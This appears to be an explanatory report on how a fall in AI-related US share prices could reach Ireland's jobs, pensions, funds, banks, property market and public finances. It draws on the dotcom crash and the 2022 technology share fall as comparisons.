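In the first half of 2026, IDA Ireland (2026) secured 190 investments from companies that promised to create 10,410 jobs. Such jobs take years to create, and other companies cut jobs in the meantime. Companies that invested in 2025 promised more than 15,300 jobs, while employment at IDA's client companies rose by 4,726 that year, according to RTÉ (2025).

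AI companies are hiring in Ireland, though in small numbers. Anthropic announced plans in March 2026 for 200 jobs there (The Irish Times, *Ireland can capture the AI dividend while mitigating the risks*, 2026). A survey by the American Chamber of Commerce Ireland found that 44 per cent of its US multinational members planned to add Irish jobs in 2027 (IrishCentral, *44% of US multinationals plan to add Irish jobs in 2027*, 2026). In a July editorial, The Irish Times (2026) suggested that rapid job growth from foreign investment might be ending.

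Most of the recent job growth has been outside technology. In 2025, foreign-owned companies added 1,267 permanent jobs in chemicals, which includes medicines, 1,104 in financial services and 804 in medical devices. These industries could keep total employment rising through a bad year for technology, but they would not necessarily hire people who lost technology jobs. A drug factory needs chemists and process engineers more than it needs advertising salespeople. The new jobs may also be in different places, since about half of the investments that IDA Ireland secured in early 2026 were outside Dublin.

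## How would a fall in AI shares reach Irish banks, funds and households?

A fall in AI shares would reach Irish households mainly through jobs and pensions, and Irish banks mainly through borrowers who could no longer repay. In November 2025 Mark Cassidy said that new tariffs or a drop in foreign investment would hit Ireland most directly. The Irish Times reported that he called the country "somewhat less exposed directly to financial market shocks" but said such shocks would inevitably spill over.

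### What Irish households own

Irish households keep most of their wealth in their homes. In May 2026 the Central Bank judged that they faced little direct risk from shares by euro area standards, according to the Irish Examiner's *Slower growth and higher inflation could 'test borrowers'*. The bank warned that a large fall in share prices could still reduce their wealth and spending.

Many people in Ireland own US shares through a pension or life insurance policy without having picked them. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Stability Review 2025:II* (2025) reported that life insurers held €320 billion of mainly unit-linked investments. The value of a unit-linked policy rises and falls with the investments behind it, so the policyholder bears most of any loss. The insurer loses some future fees, which depend on the value of the investments. Insurers' other investments came to €121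 billion, about half of them in bonds and similar assets.

Only part of the €320 billion is in US shares, and some of the total belongs to people outside Ireland, because Dublin is a base for insurers that sell policies across Europe. In 2024, 72 per cent of the premiums that Irish insurers and reinsurers collected were for risks abroad. That figure covers every kind of insurance, so the foreign share of unit-linked policies could be quite different. Workplace pension schemes hold well over €100 billion, some of it through the same policies. The State's automatic pension scheme, My Future Fund, began only in January 2026, so its members have saved little in it so far.

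A saver with a pension pot of €100,000 might have €60,000 of it in a fund that tracks the world's shares. US companies make up roughly 65 per cent of such a fund, so the saver would have about €39,000 in US shares. If these fell by 30 per cent, the pot would lose €11,700, or about 12 per cent. A 35-year-old has decades to recover, while people close to retirement often hold less in shares because they have moved much of their money into bonds.

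The effect on the whole economy would probably be modest. Suppose Irish households together held €100 billion in US shares, a round number for illustration. A 30 per cent fall would cost them €30 billion. If they cut their yearly spending by three cents for each euro lost, which is within the usual range of economists' estimates, they would spend €900 million less a year. That is under 0.3 per cent of Ireland's modified national income. The true effect might be smaller still, because most people cannot spend their pension savings until they retire.

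Technology employees who keep the shares they receive as pay have much more to lose. Their savings and salary depend on the same company, so they could lose a large part of both in the same year.

### Why the fund industry looks so exposed

Investment funds based in Ireland have assets of roughly €5 trillion, about fifteen times the country's modified national income. Many of them hold US shares, partly for tax reasons. The US normally taxes dividends that its companies pay to foreign investors at 30 per cent, but its tax treaty with Ireland cuts the rate to 15 per cent for many Irish funds. Asset managers therefore like to set up funds in Dublin and sell them across Europe, which makes Ireland look like one of the world's larger owners of US shares in international statistics.

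Most of the savers who own these funds live outside Ireland. If a Dublin fund holds €1 billion of US shares for savers in Germany and Italy, a 30 per cent fall costs those savers €300 million. The Irish administrators, lawyers and auditors who look after the fund might earn 0.05 per cent of its assets a year, so their income would drop from €500,000 to €350,000. The State would lose little, because it does not tax the gains that such funds make for foreign investors.

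Private credit funds, for example, are large but have limited importance to the domestic economy. Those based in Ireland grew from €18.1 billion in 2019 to €70 billion in 2024. The Central Bank found that they had only about €1 billion of credit outstanding to Irish borrowers, and that Irish households and businesses owned less than €0.5 billion of their shares.

### How a fund can spread losses

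Like index funds, other funds may have to sell assets unrelated to AI when investors withdraw, and borrowing adds to the pressure to sell. Suppose a fund has €800 million from investors, who can withdraw on any working day, and a loan of €200 million. Half of its assets are US technology shares, which then fall by 30 per cent. Worried investors withdraw a fifth of their remaining money. The lender does not let the loan exceed a fifth of the fund's assets.

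| € million | At the start | After the fall | After withdrawals and repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology shares | 500 | 350 | 350 |
| Corporate bonds | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Cash | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total assets | 1,000 | 850 | 650 |
| Loan | 200 | 200 | 130 |
| Investors' money | 800 | 650 | 520 |

The fund's assets lose 15 per cent of their value, but its investors lose 19 per cent because of the loan. The fund then has to pay €130 million to the departing investors and €70 million to the lender. The manager does not want to sell shares at a low price, so the fund spends all its cash and sells €100 million of bonds. The sale pushes down the price of those bonds. Other funds that own them report losses, and their investors may start to withdraw too.

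The investors who stayed now own a fund with no cash and 54 per cent of its assets in technology shares. They would have done better to leave early, and investors who understand this have a reason to withdraw quickly. Managers can discourage a rush by charging departing investors the cost of selling assets, or by limiting withdrawals. Many funds avoid the problem by not allowing withdrawals during their life. Such funds made up 69 per cent of Ireland's private credit funds by value.

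Something similar happened in September 2022, when British government bond prices fell sharply. Funds based largely in Ireland and Luxembourg had used borrowed money to invest in those bonds for British pension schemes. They had to sell quickly, which drove prices down further until the Bank of England intervened. Although the funds were largely based abroad, most of the damage was in Britain. The Central Bank now requires Irish funds of this type to hold enough assets to survive another large rise in bond yields.

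Some groups of Ireland-based funds again needed more cash when US tariffs unsettled markets in April 2025, Makhlouf told reporters, according to IrishCentral. A year later, in a statement republished by the BIS, he pointed to a spike in withdrawals from some US private credit funds. The European Central Bank warned in November 2026 that rising borrowing and withdrawals could leave investment funds short of cash.

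Borrowing varies a lot from fund to fund. Hedge funds often borrow to increase their bets, and *Financial Stability Risk Assessment of Irish Hedge Funds* (Fragkou, Kostons and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Central Bank, found substantial diversity among them. Average borrowing could therefore be low even if a few funds would have to sell a lot at once.

Non-banks also lend directly to Irish companies. In 2024 they made 36.5 per cent of new loans to small and medium-sized businesses, and more than half of new loans to those in real estate. These lenders raise much of their own money on financial markets. If a fall in AI shares scared investors into withholding that money, a builder in Limerick who owned no AI shares could still find it harder to get a loan. Fewer homes would be built too, since new apartments depend heavily on outside investors.

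### From lost jobs to unpaid loans

Irish banks face little direct risk from the technology companies, because multinationals in Ireland raise most of their money abroad or from other companies in the same group. In its slides for analysts, the Central Bank of Ireland (2026) described the Irish financial sector's direct exposure to AI-related market shocks as limited.

The European Central Bank made a similar judgement about euro area banks, but found they had strong links to non-banks. Banks lend to funds and take deposits and other funding from them. A fund that is short of cash may withdraw its deposits or sell bonds issued by banks. In Ireland, these links are much weaker at the three domestic retail banks (AIB, Bank of Ireland and Permanent TSB) than at the international banks based in Dublin, whose customers are mostly abroad.

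A fall in AI shares would hurt the domestic banks if their customers lost income. A couple who each earn €55,000 and have borrowed €440,000 over 30 years at 4 per cent would pay €2,100 a month, about 30 per cent of their combined take-home pay. If one of them lost their job, the payment would take about 60 per cent of the other's take-home pay. Unemployment benefit and any savings would help for a while, but a long search for work could put the mortgage into arrears.

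Few households were under heavy pressure from debt before the November 2026 warning. Household debt fell from 225 per cent of disposable income in 2009 to 93 per cent in early 2025. In each industry that the Central Bank examined, fewer than a tenth of borrowers spent more than 35 per cent of their net income on debt, although technology and finance workers were more stretched than those in manufacturing.

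The Central Bank's November 2025 estimates of the effects of an escalation in geopolitical tension were also fairly reassuring. Borrowers who needed more than 70 per cent of their net income for debt payments and basic expenses would owe 8.7 per cent of mortgage balances, up from 6.4 per cent. In 2013, after the property crash, the figure was 15.7 per cent. But most of the strain in that scenario came from lower incomes rather than long-term unemployment. Technology redundancies would be harder on the affected households, even if there were fewer of them.

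Smaller firms would be under more pressure than households. In the same scenario, the profit margin of the typical small or medium-sized business would fall from 23 per cent to below 13 per cent by 2027. Between 10 and 15 per cent of these businesses would run short of cash, compared with 5 per cent in 2024. Computer services firms looked especially vulnerable, because over a third of them had liabilities worth more than 80 per cent of their assets.

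### Offices without tenants

Technology companies have long been among Dublin's largest office tenants. When a tenant leaves, the building can lose value because it earns less rent and because buyers will pay less for each euro of rent.

Suppose an office earns €5 million a year in rent and buyers will pay 20 times that, so it is worth €100 million. Its owner has a loan of €50 million. The technology company that rents the office moves out, and after a long wait a new tenant agrees to pay €4 million a year. Buyers, now more cautious, will pay only 16 times the rent, so the office is worth €64 million. The loan, which was half of the building's value, is now 78 per cent of it. The bank has not lost anything yet, but the owner may be unable to refinance the loan when it falls due.

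Dublin's office vacancy rate was 16.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, even while technology shares were booming, though it had fallen from 19 per cent earlier that year. In June 2025, 13 per cent of the domestic banks' commercial property loans by value were in arrears, on eased terms or otherwise performing badly, compared with 6 per cent of other loans to small and medium-sized businesses. Commercial property prices had started to rise again by early 2026, so the banks would enter a new downturn in a recovering market. But older offices that use a lot of energy were still hard to let and would probably be worst affected if technology companies needed less space.

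### The 2025 stress test

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors or other lenders lost anything. Regulators compare this with the bank's loans and other assets, counting risky ones more heavily. If a bank has €100 billion of assets weighted this way and €15 billion of capital, its capital ratio is 15 per cent.

Every two years the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, tests how far a severe recession would reduce these ratios. In its 2025 scenario, world trade broke down amid geopolitical conflict and Irish unemployment reached 11.7 per cent. The Irish banks' capital ratio fell by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points for EU banks as a whole. For the bank in the example, a 2.5-point fall would mean losing €2.5 billion of its €15 billion. In May 2026 the Central Bank showed that the Irish banks would have had more capital than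 it required even at the lowest point of the test.

Unemployment in the test was far higher than the 5.7 per cent that might follow if foreign technology companies cut a tenth of their staff.

However, the scenario assumed higher interest rates, which raised Irish banks' income from lending and offset some of their losses on bad loans. If AI shares crashed, central banks might cut rates to support the economy, and Irish banks would then lose that extra income. High inflation could make central banks slow to cut in 2026 or 2027, but a bad recession with falling rates is quite possible and would be a harder test. The three domestic banks also have similar businesses and lend mostly against property, so the same fall in house or office prices would hurt them all.

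The next EU-wide test is due in 2027. For 2026 the European Central Bank planned a different exercise, in which each bank had to work out which geopolitical events could reduce its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. This may help banks find their weak spots, but it is less useful for comparing them, because each bank chooses its own scenario.

### Capital buffers and mortgage limits

The Central Bank's main capital buffer is the countercyclical capital buffer, which it can raise in good times and cut in bad ones. It applies to banks' lending in Ireland. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, a bank with €100 billion of Irish loans, weighted for risk, must hold €1.5 billion of extra capital. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the Central Bank cut the rate from 1 per cent to zero so that banks could absorb losses and keep lending.

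The main rules, which the Central Bank left in place in November 2026, were:

| Rule | Level |
|---|---|
| Countercyclical capital buffer | 1.5% |
| Additional buffer for six large or important banks | 0.5% to 1.5%, depending on the bank |
| Mortgage for a first-time buyer | up to 4 times income |
| Mortgage for other home buyers | up to 3.5 times income |
| Mortgage on the buyer's own home | up to 90% of its value |
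| Mortgage on a property to rent out | up to 70% of its value |
| Debt of Irish property funds | up to 60% of assets |

Banks may exceed the mortgage limits for 15 per cent of new lending to home buyers and 10 per cent of lending to landlords. The limit based on income makes borrowers more likely to keep up payments if their circumstances worsen, and the limit based on the home's value protects the bank if they cannot. When a buyer has paid a 10 per cent deposit, the home can lose a tenth of its value before it is worth less than the loan. The 60 per cent limit for property funds works in a similar way. A fund that owned only the office in the example would be well above 60 per cent after its tenant left, so funds have good reason to borrow less than the maximum.

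The Central Bank said risks had risen but changed none of these rules. It sets the countercyclical buffer mainly according to how fast credit is growing at home, and these risks came from abroad. When it confirmed the buffer rate on 30 July 2026, the Central Bank of Ireland (2026) explained that 1.5 per cent was right for times when cyclical risk was "neither elevated nor subdued". Mortgage lending was growing, but broadly in line with incomes and demand.

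A higher buffer would also have come late, because banks normally get a year's notice of an increase. A decision in November 2026 would have taken full effect in November 2027, and by then the economy might have needed more lending, not less. In July, the Central Bank had already noticed signs of slower growth, including in the labour market. In his November statement, reported by The Dublin Channel, Makhlouf spoke of the need to preserve resilience rather than increase it. Similarly, the European Central Bank (2026) announced the same day that it would keep its capital requirements for euro area banks broadly stable in 2027.

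The Central Bank could reasonably have asked for a larger buffer. Banks can build up capital most easily while they are profitable, and the domestic banks earned a healthy 10 per cent on their shareholders' money in mid-2025. A rate of 2 per cent would have given the Central Bank more to release in a crisis. But the Irish banks had come through a severe test with capital to spare, and a slightly larger buffer would not have reduced Ireland's dependence on a few companies for tax, which is a greater weakness.

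The money in a capital buffer belongs to the banks, and the government cannot spend it. If a large technology company's falling profits cost the State €2 billion a year in tax, the Central Bank could cut the buffer to zero and the State would still be €2 billion short. It would have to use its savings, borrow, raise taxes or spend less. Higher taxes or lower spending would leave households and firms with less money to repay their loans, so the loss of tax could eventually affect the banks as well.

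## Did earlier falls in technology shares hurt Ireland?

Irish corporation tax receipts rose during two steep falls in US technology shares, the dotcom crash of 2000 to 2002 and the fall of 2022. During the dotcom crash, several companies closed or shrank Irish factories and economic growth roughly halved. After the 2022 fall, technology companies cut a few thousand Irish jobs and the economy kept growing. Corporation tax receipts fell in 2008, when technology shares also plunged, but Ireland's property crash and the world financial crisis happened at the same time, so it is hard to isolate any effect of technology shares.

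### The dotcom crash, 2000 to 2002

The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index made up largely of technology companies, fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002. *The boundaryless cluster* (Green, Cunningham and colleagues, 2001) described Ireland's technology industry at the time as mainly electronics factories, along with software and call centres. In 1999, a third of the personal computers sold in Europe were assembled in Ireland, according to Silicon Republic's *Plotting a post-manufacturing future*.

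Several internet companies in Ireland failed early in 2001. Ebeon closed without warning in January and made about 170 people redundant. When Formus Broadband closed in March, its Irish executives' shares in the US parent became worthless overnight, according to The Irish Times' *Dotcom meltdown*. The Irish Times' *PC-makers first Irish casualties of US decline* reported that analysts at the time thought changes in the US technology market took six to twelve months to reach Europe.

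Manufacturers cut far more jobs. Motorola had already made 750 Irish workers redundant in 2000, according to Eurofound's *Job losses hit information technology sector* (2001), which lists the main cuts that followed between May and August 2001:

- Gateway, a US computer maker, closed its Dublin plant and European headquarters, with the loss of 900 jobs.
- Xerox cut 400 jobs in Dundalk.
- Dell sought 200 voluntary redundancies in Limerick and expected another 125 in Bray and Dublin.
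- Intel sought up to 170 voluntary redundancies.
- Nortel cut 90 jobs in Galway, and 800 across the border in Belfast.

The 2001 cuts in the Republic came to about 1,900 jobs. Mudd (2005) wrote in *Celtic Tiger Losing Its Teeth* that another 2,000 jobs were at risk among Gateway's contractors. Even so, a broker quoted in *Broker warns more firms could follow Gateway* (The Irish Times) called the Irish losses "surprisingly low" for such a severe slowdown. The Irish Times reported that the high-tech sector employed about 50,000 people.

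In 2001, the foreign companies that IDA Ireland supported created 13,500 jobs and cut 17,500. It was their first net loss in 15 years, and the agency blamed it mainly on the slowdown in information technology, according to Bushe (2011). The net loss of 4,000 jobs was about 3 per cent of the 138,000 jobs at these companies across all industries.

| Year | Nasdaq Composite | Corporation tax | Jobs at IDA-backed companies | Growth in GDP |
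|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | +86% | €3.4 billion | rose | about 10% |
| 2000 | −39% | €3.9 billion | rose | about 10% |
| 2001 | −21% | €4.2 billion | fell by 4,021 | 5–6% |
| 2002 | −32% | €4.8 billion | fell | about 6% |
| 2003 | +50% | €5.2 billion | fell | 3–4% |

The tax figures for 1999 to 2001 come from a ministerial answer to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2003), and those for 2002 and 2003 from the Revenue Commissioners' *Statistical Report 2005*. The growth figures are for gross domestic product (GDP), which includes multinationals' profits, and are approximate because the Central Statistics Office (CSO) has revised them several times. The jobs column covers all industries because the CSO's information and communication category leaves out computer factories, where most of the job cuts were made. Employment in that category, which includes software and telecommunications, rose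 from 65,000 in 1998 to about 88,000 in 2008 despite the crash.

#### What happened to tax

The steady rise in corporation tax is partly misleading. Manufacturers then paid a special rate of 10 per cent, while the standard rate for other companies fell in steps from 28 per cent in 1999 to 12.5 per cent in 2003, according to The Irish Times' *Tax rate cut costs €400m annually*. Another parliamentary answer, Oireachtas (2004), shows how much tax companies owed for each accounting year, regardless of when they paid it. Companies using the 10 per cent rate owed €2,716 million for accounting years ending in the twelve months to March 2001, and €2,521 million, or 7 per cent less, for those ending in calendar 2001. Their rate had not changed, so their profits had probably fallen. Drug makers and food companies used the same rate, so technology profits could have fallen by much more.

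Receipts nevertheless rose by more than 15 per cent in 2002. A change in payment dates probably explains much of this, because from that year companies had to pay some of their tax before their accounting year ended. The government phased the change in over five years, which raised receipts each year without increasing the tax that companies owed.

Receipts from other taxes weakened more. Growth in total tax receipts fell from 14.9 per cent in 2000 to 3.2 per cent in 2001, according to Oireachtas (2006). Income tax receipts fell by 3 per cent in 2002, although the government had also cut income tax rates. Receipts from capital gains tax, which people pay when they sell shares or property at a profit, fell by 29 per cent that year. This tax responds most directly to share prices, but it had raised only €882 million in 2001, so the State lost about €250 million. The budget went from a surplus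 of almost 5 per cent of GDP in 2000 to a small deficit by 2002, as tax cuts and higher spending added to the effect of slower growth.

#### How Ireland recovered

By 2002, Dell and Apple were the only large computer makers still assembling in Ireland, and Apple had sharply reduced its operation. Yet unemployment stayed low. The economist Frank Barry told Silicon Republic that almost all of these changes had done fairly little harm to the workers involved. He credited the strong economy and the skills workers had gained in the factories.

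The economy never went into recession. Technology's part in the slowdown is harder to judge, because Ireland also had an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 and could not have kept growing at 10 per cent a year. The later recovery was also less healthy than it looked. Social Europe's *Ireland’s route from boom to bubble to bust* puts job growth between 2001 and 2007 at 3.9 per cent a year, but attributes it to low interest rates and loosely regulated lending and construction. Many of the new jobs disappeared after 2008. Ireland had partly replaced its lost technology growth with a property bubble, which did far more damage than the dotcom crash.

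### The share fall of 2022

In 2022 the Nasdaq Composite fell by a third. Meta's shares lost 64 per cent over the year, Amazon's about 50 per cent, Alphabet's 39 per cent, and Microsoft's and Apple's a little under 30 per cent each. Their share prices had more than doubled over the previous two years. *The Role of the ICT Services Sector in the Irish Economy* (Conefrey, Keenan and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Central Bank, attributed the technology sector's slowdown to inflation, a return to normal after the pandemic and earlier overestimates of growth. Rising interest rates also contributed.

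| Year | Nasdaq Composite | Corporation tax | Technology jobs | Domestic demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +21% | €15.3 billion | rose | +5.8% |
| 2022 | −33% | €22.6 billion | rose to 164,600 | +8.4% (estimate) |
| 2023 | +43% | €23.8 billion | fell at foreign-owned companies | +2.2% (forecast) |

Domestic demand here means what households, businesses and the government spend in Ireland, excluding items such as aircraft for leasing that distort the total. The figures come from the ESRI's *Quarterly Economic Commentary, Winter 2022* (McQuinn, O'Toole and colleagues, December 2022). GDP, which multinationals distort, swung much more. It grew by 8.6 per cent in 2022 and shrank by 5.5 per cent in 2023, according to the NTMA.

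Corporation tax receipts rose by 48 per cent in the year of the share fall, according to the government website gov.ie. Technology companies accounted for only part of the rise. Manufacturers, including makers of drugs and computer hardware, supplied 77 per cent of the increase, RTÉ reported. Their payments more than doubled to just over €10 billion, and over half of that came from pharmaceutical companies, which were still earning large sums from Covid products.

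#### The layoffs

Conefrey and colleagues counted the redundancies that technology companies with Irish operations announced between February 2022 and February 2023. Companies had confirmed 1,474 job cuts in Ireland. Dell, Hewlett Packard, IBM and SAP had announced only worldwide totals, so the economists assumed that Ireland's share of each company's cuts would match its share of the company's staff. This brought the estimate to 2,307 jobs, or 1.4 per cent of employment in the sector.

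| Company | Jobs cut worldwide | Share of its staff | Jobs cut in Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18,000 | 1.2% | 0 |
| Alphabet | 12,000 | 6% | 240 |
| Meta | 11,000 | 13% | 350 |
| Microsoft | 10,000 | 5% | 120 |
| Salesforce | 7,900 | 10% | 200 |
| Twitter | 3,500 | 50% | 140 |

The technology sector had added about 37,000 jobs since the end of 2019, so the redundancies reversed only 6 per cent of the pandemic hiring. But the redundancy count ended early, and permanent jobs at foreign-owned technology companies fell by about 4,200 between 2022 and 2024. Hiring also slowed, and at the end of 2022 the sector's vacancy rate fell below the national average for the first time since records began in 2008.

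The cuts were still far too small to cause a recession. Most of the people who lost their jobs had degrees and were looking for work when unemployment was low. Hourly pay in the sector had risen by an average of 9.4 per cent in 2022, which helped to keep income tax receipts growing.

### Why the two falls had different effects

#### Profits

Gateway had lost money for three quarters in a row when it left Ireland, and 2001 was the first year that personal computer sales fell in Europe. Gateway's share price reflected this weaker demand.

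In 2022, by contrast, some of the companies whose shares fell made record profits. Apple's worldwide profit rose by about 5 per cent in its financial year, and Microsoft's by about 19 per cent. Alphabet's profit fell by a fifth and Meta's by about two-fifths, but they paid less Irish tax than Apple and Microsoft. Total company profits in Ireland rose by nearly 20 per cent, according to CSO figures in the Irish Examiner's *Ten companies contributed 57% of total corporation tax take in 2022*.

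#### Factories and intellectual property

An assembly plant employs many people but earns little profit on each sale, so if it closes, the country loses mainly wages. Eurofound noted in 2001 that companies such as Gateway and Dell could move such work quite cheaply, while Apple and IBM made more complex products with skilled staff who were harder to replace.

By 2022 the State's exposure to the technology sector had shifted from jobs to tax, because the largest technology companies in Ireland earned most of their profit from software and other intellectual property. From 2014 to 2021, the value that the information and communication sector added to the economy rose by €55.6 billion. Profits made up €47.4 billion of this and pay only €6 billion, according to Conefrey and colleagues. McQuinn and colleagues calculate that the sector would have produced €13 billion in 2019, instead of €47 billion,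 if its workers had been as productive as those in Belgium, which ranked second in Europe. Differences in workers' skill cannot explain a gap this large, so it must come largely from the intellectual property that companies keep in Ireland.

#### Concentration of tax

Corporation tax rose from about 15 per cent of all tax in 2001 to 27.5 per cent in 2022, and it came from fewer companies. At the time of the dotcom crash, more than 5,000 companies using the manufacturers' rate paid about three-fifths of all corporation tax. The ten largest payers provided an average of 24 per cent of receipts between 2008 and 2012, according to Purdue's 2018 NTMA paper, *Impacts of the US economy on Ireland*. Cronin's figure for 2008 is higher, at 32 per cent, probably because it combines companies in the same group. By 2022 the top ten paid 57 per cent.

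Because a few companies pay much of Ireland's corporation tax, the effect on the budget depends on which of them have a bad year. Ireland was fortunate in 2022 that profits fell at Meta and Alphabet but rose at Apple, Microsoft and the drug makers. The same fall in share prices could have caused a large budget shortfall if profits had been distributed differently among these companies.

### Estimates of how Ireland responds to US shocks

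Economists have also tried to measure Ireland's response using every quarter of data instead of two dramatic episodes. Purdue used figures from 1995 to 2017 in a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them. The variables included US GDP, the price of oil, and Irish output, exports, wages and unemployment. Purdue started by assuming that each variable would stay close to its latest value, and departed from that assumption only as far as the data required.

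Purdue then fed an unexpected change in US growth into the model, followed the effects for 20 quarters and calculated:

elasticity = total response of the Irish variable ÷ total response of US GDP

An elasticity of 1 means that Ireland moves one for one with the US. Purdue estimated an elasticity of 1.16 for Irish GDP as a whole, 1.32 for the industries that multinationals dominate and 0.80 for the rest of the economy.

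A 1 per cent fall in US GDP would cost Ireland €300 million in corporation tax over five years, or a little under 4 per cent of annual receipts when the estimate was made. The same proportion of 2025 receipts would be about €1.2 billion. That figure may be too low because the tax has become more concentrated.

The model fits the dotcom years reasonably well. US growth slowed by about 3 percentage points between 2000 and 2001, which would imply a slowdown of about 3.5 points in Ireland. The actual slowdown was 4 to 5 points. This is only a rough check, because Purdue's data include those years, but it suggests that general weakness in the US economy could account for most of Ireland's slowdown. Purdue warned that the model would be less useful if the relationship between the two countries changed, for example if US companies withdrew their investment.

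Central Bank economists used a larger model, which linked many countries, and data from 1980 to 2016. They found that global shocks could affect Ireland more than the US, the UK or the euro area, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland is more exposed to external shocks*. An unexpected rise of a quarter of a percentage point in US interest rates would reduce Irish GDP by 0.56 per cent. At that rate, the increases of more than 4 points in 2022 would have reduced GDP by almost a tenth, but it grew by 8.6 per cent that year. This is not a fair test of the model, because much of the 2022 increase was a response to inflation and was largely expected by the end. The comparison still shows how far a few multinationals can push Irish GDP from its usual pattern.

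Neither study looked at technology shares. The Department of Finance did in July 2026, as Reuters' *Ireland highly exposed to AI-related U.S. equity price correction, finance ministry says* (2026) reported. In its central scenario, an AI-related correction lowers US share prices by about 10 per cent, and they recover gradually. Within a year, the effects on Ireland, compared with no correction, would be:

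| Measure | Effect of a 10 per cent fall |
|---|---|
| Domestic demand | −1.6% |
| Investment | −4.5% |
| Exports | −2.6% |
| Household spending | −0.7% |
| Employment growth | −0.7 percentage points |

A fall of 20 per cent would reduce domestic demand by about 3.25 per cent, almost exactly twice the effect of a 10 per cent fall. In a real crash the effect might not be proportional, because a large fall in shares can force borrowers to default, which a small one rarely does.

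The 2022 episode does not fit this estimate well. The S&P 500 fell by 19 per cent that year, so the estimate implies that domestic demand was about 3 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Demand grew by over 8 per cent, so without the fall in shares it would have had to grow by more than 11 per cent. That is conceivable for an economy reopening after a pandemic, but it seems high. However, the department was studying a correction caused by trouble in AI, which could do more harm than one caused by higher interest rates, like the one in 2022.

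The Irish Times' *How bad would an AI crash really be for Ireland?* (2026) called the department's attempt limited but useful. One limit is that domestic demand includes spending on data centres. The department has said that much of their equipment is probably imported and that they directly employ few people, according to the Irish Examiner's *Employment boost from data centres 'relatively limited'*. If a company cancelled a €1 billion data centre that would have included €700 million of imported servers, domestic demand would fall by €1 billion, but Irish builders and suppliers would lose at most €300 million. Household spending and employment are therefore better guides to how much people in Ireland would suffer.

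### How far the past applies to AI

The 2022 fall in technology shares is good evidence that a drop in share prices does not by itself reduce Irish corporation tax. If AI shares fell because investors wanted a higher return, but customers kept paying for software and computing, Ireland might again lose a few thousand jobs and little tax revenue.

But technology companies in 2022 could pay for their investment with their own cash. When Meta's shares collapsed, it cut staff and spending, and its profits recovered within a year. A company with bonds to repay and long leases on data centres would find it much harder to cut costs that quickly. Technology companies also depended less on one another's investment in 2022, so a cut by one did less damage to the others' profits.

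The 2022 fall was also short. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and enthusiasm for AI helped lift the Nasdaq back to its old peak in early 2024. After the dotcom crash, the index took 15 years to recover. A long slump would give companies more time to run out of money and more reason to reconsider their foreign operations.

If customers bought less AI than companies had built for, the dotcom crash would be the closer comparison, because profits fell then as well as share prices. Ireland has few computer assembly lines left, so it would probably lose fewer factory jobs than it did then, but more tax revenue. The earlier falls are little help in estimating how much more. The State depended much less on technology profits when they fell in 2001. It depended on them heavily by 2022, but the profits of its largest technology taxpayers were still rising that year.

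## How large a loss could the Irish State absorb?

Ireland could probably lose all of Microsoft's corporation tax and still come close to balancing its budget for a few years. If it lost all of its windfall corporation tax, it would run deficits of about €21 billion a year by 2030, on the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's figures. The State could borrow to cover these for a time, but it would eventually have to raise taxes or cut spending.

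### The underlying budget balance

The underlying budget balance is the government's budget balance without windfall corporation tax. The October 2026 budget implies the following figures for 2026, in billions of euro:

6.7 (surplus) − 18.8 (windfall) = −12.1 (underlying deficit)

In effect, the government is saving €6.7 billion of the windfall and spending the other €12.1 billion. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council made projections up to 2030 in August, before the budget:

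| Year | Budget balance | Windfall corporation tax | Underlying balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | €11.5 billion | €18.4 billion | −€6.9 billion |
| 2026 | €9.0 billion | €20.0 billion | −€11.0 billion |
| 2027 | €8.4 billion | €21.3 billion | −€12.9 billion |
| 2028 | €6.0 billion | €23.0 billion | −€17.0 billion |
| 2029 | €1.4 billion | €21.8 billion | −€20.4 billion |
| 2030 | €5.6 billion | €26.7 billion | −€21.1 billion |

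The underlying deficit triples in five years, although the ordinary budget balance stays in surplus. Ireland has had a misleading surplus before. In 2006 taxes on a property boom kept its budget comfortably in surplus, but by 2008 it had a deficit of about 7 per cent of GDP.

The underlying balance is not a forecast, because the whole windfall is unlikely to disappear at once.

The government also publishes a cash measure, the exchequer balance, which counts money paid into the State's savings funds as spending. *Government forecast to record €1.4bn Exchequer deficit, according to pre-budget White Paper* (McNally, 2026) could therefore report a forecast deficit for 2026 four days before ministers announced a surplus.

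### Makhlouf's letter of July 2026

In his annual pre-budget letter to the Minister for Finance, Central Bank Governor Makhlouf warned in July 2026 that the underlying deficit could reach €25.7 billion, or 5.8 per cent of modified national income, by 2030 if the government kept spending more than it had planned (Central Bank of Ireland, *Governor’s Pre-Budget Letter Published*, 2026). In September the Central Bank gave a parliamentary committee a lower figure of €20 billion for the same year, according to The Irish Times' *Government’s underlying budget deficit on course to hit €20bn by 2030* (2026).

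The higher figure is not especially pessimistic. An overrun usually becomes part of the next year's spending, so four overruns of €1.4 billion each would add €5.6 billion to annual spending by 2030, about the difference between the two figures. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council found that overruns in day-to-day spending had averaged 2.6 per cent of the budgeted amount since 2014, excluding 2020 to 2022. That would be €2.4 billion a year at 2025 spending levels.

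Makhlouf noted that corporation tax now supplies 23 per cent of government revenue, about twice its earlier share. Its share of tax revenue alone is higher, at almost a third, because government revenue also includes social insurance and other income. He wanted a broader tax base, rigorous control of spending and a binding Irish budget rule. But the first of his five priorities was more housing and better transport, energy and water networks, and he called the government's investment potentially transformative. He also wanted stronger Irish-owned businesses, which could in time make the State less dependent on multinationals.

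### Debt, cash and savings

The State has room to borrow. Its debt was on course to be about 58 per cent of modified national income in 2026, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Supporting items Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026). It passed 150 per cent after the crash of 2008. Net debt, which subtracts cash and other assets that the State could use fairly quickly, was on course to be 42 per cent in 2026, or €149 billion. Those assets therefore come to roughly €55 billion, though the government has already earmarked some of them.

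Lenders would probably keep lending to a country in this position through a moderate loss of tax revenue, but they might charge higher interest if other governments needed to borrow heavily at the same time. The Central Bank's November warning about rising sovereign risk matters here because a worldwide slump after a fall in AI shares would increase many countries' deficits at once.

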